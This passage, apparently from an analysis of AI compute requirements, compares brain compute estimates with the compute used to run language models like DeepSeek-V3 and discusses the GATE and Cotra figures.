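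The comparison also covers only part of what a brain does. A person sees, moves and keeps learning, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed as it runs. Some of the missing learning could take little compute. Calculating how to adjust the parameters after each token brings the total to about three times the compute needed to run the model, or 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s here, which is still only 1/90 of the budget. But nobody has shown that applying this method continuously would let a model learn as flexibly as a person does.

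This check can show that a small amount of compute is enough for a task, if a model performs the task with that amount. But if no model can perform the task, the reason may be missing software or training, so the failure doesn't show that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little.

For tasks that models already do well, the compute used to run the models suggests a requirement well below 10^15 FLOP/s. It also casts doubt on raising the brain figure for AI systems, as Cotra and *GATE* did to allow for less efficient designs. The requirement in *GATE*, 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, is more than 8,000 times the figure calculated for DeepSeek-V3. However, it describes the hardest tasks and could still be right for them.
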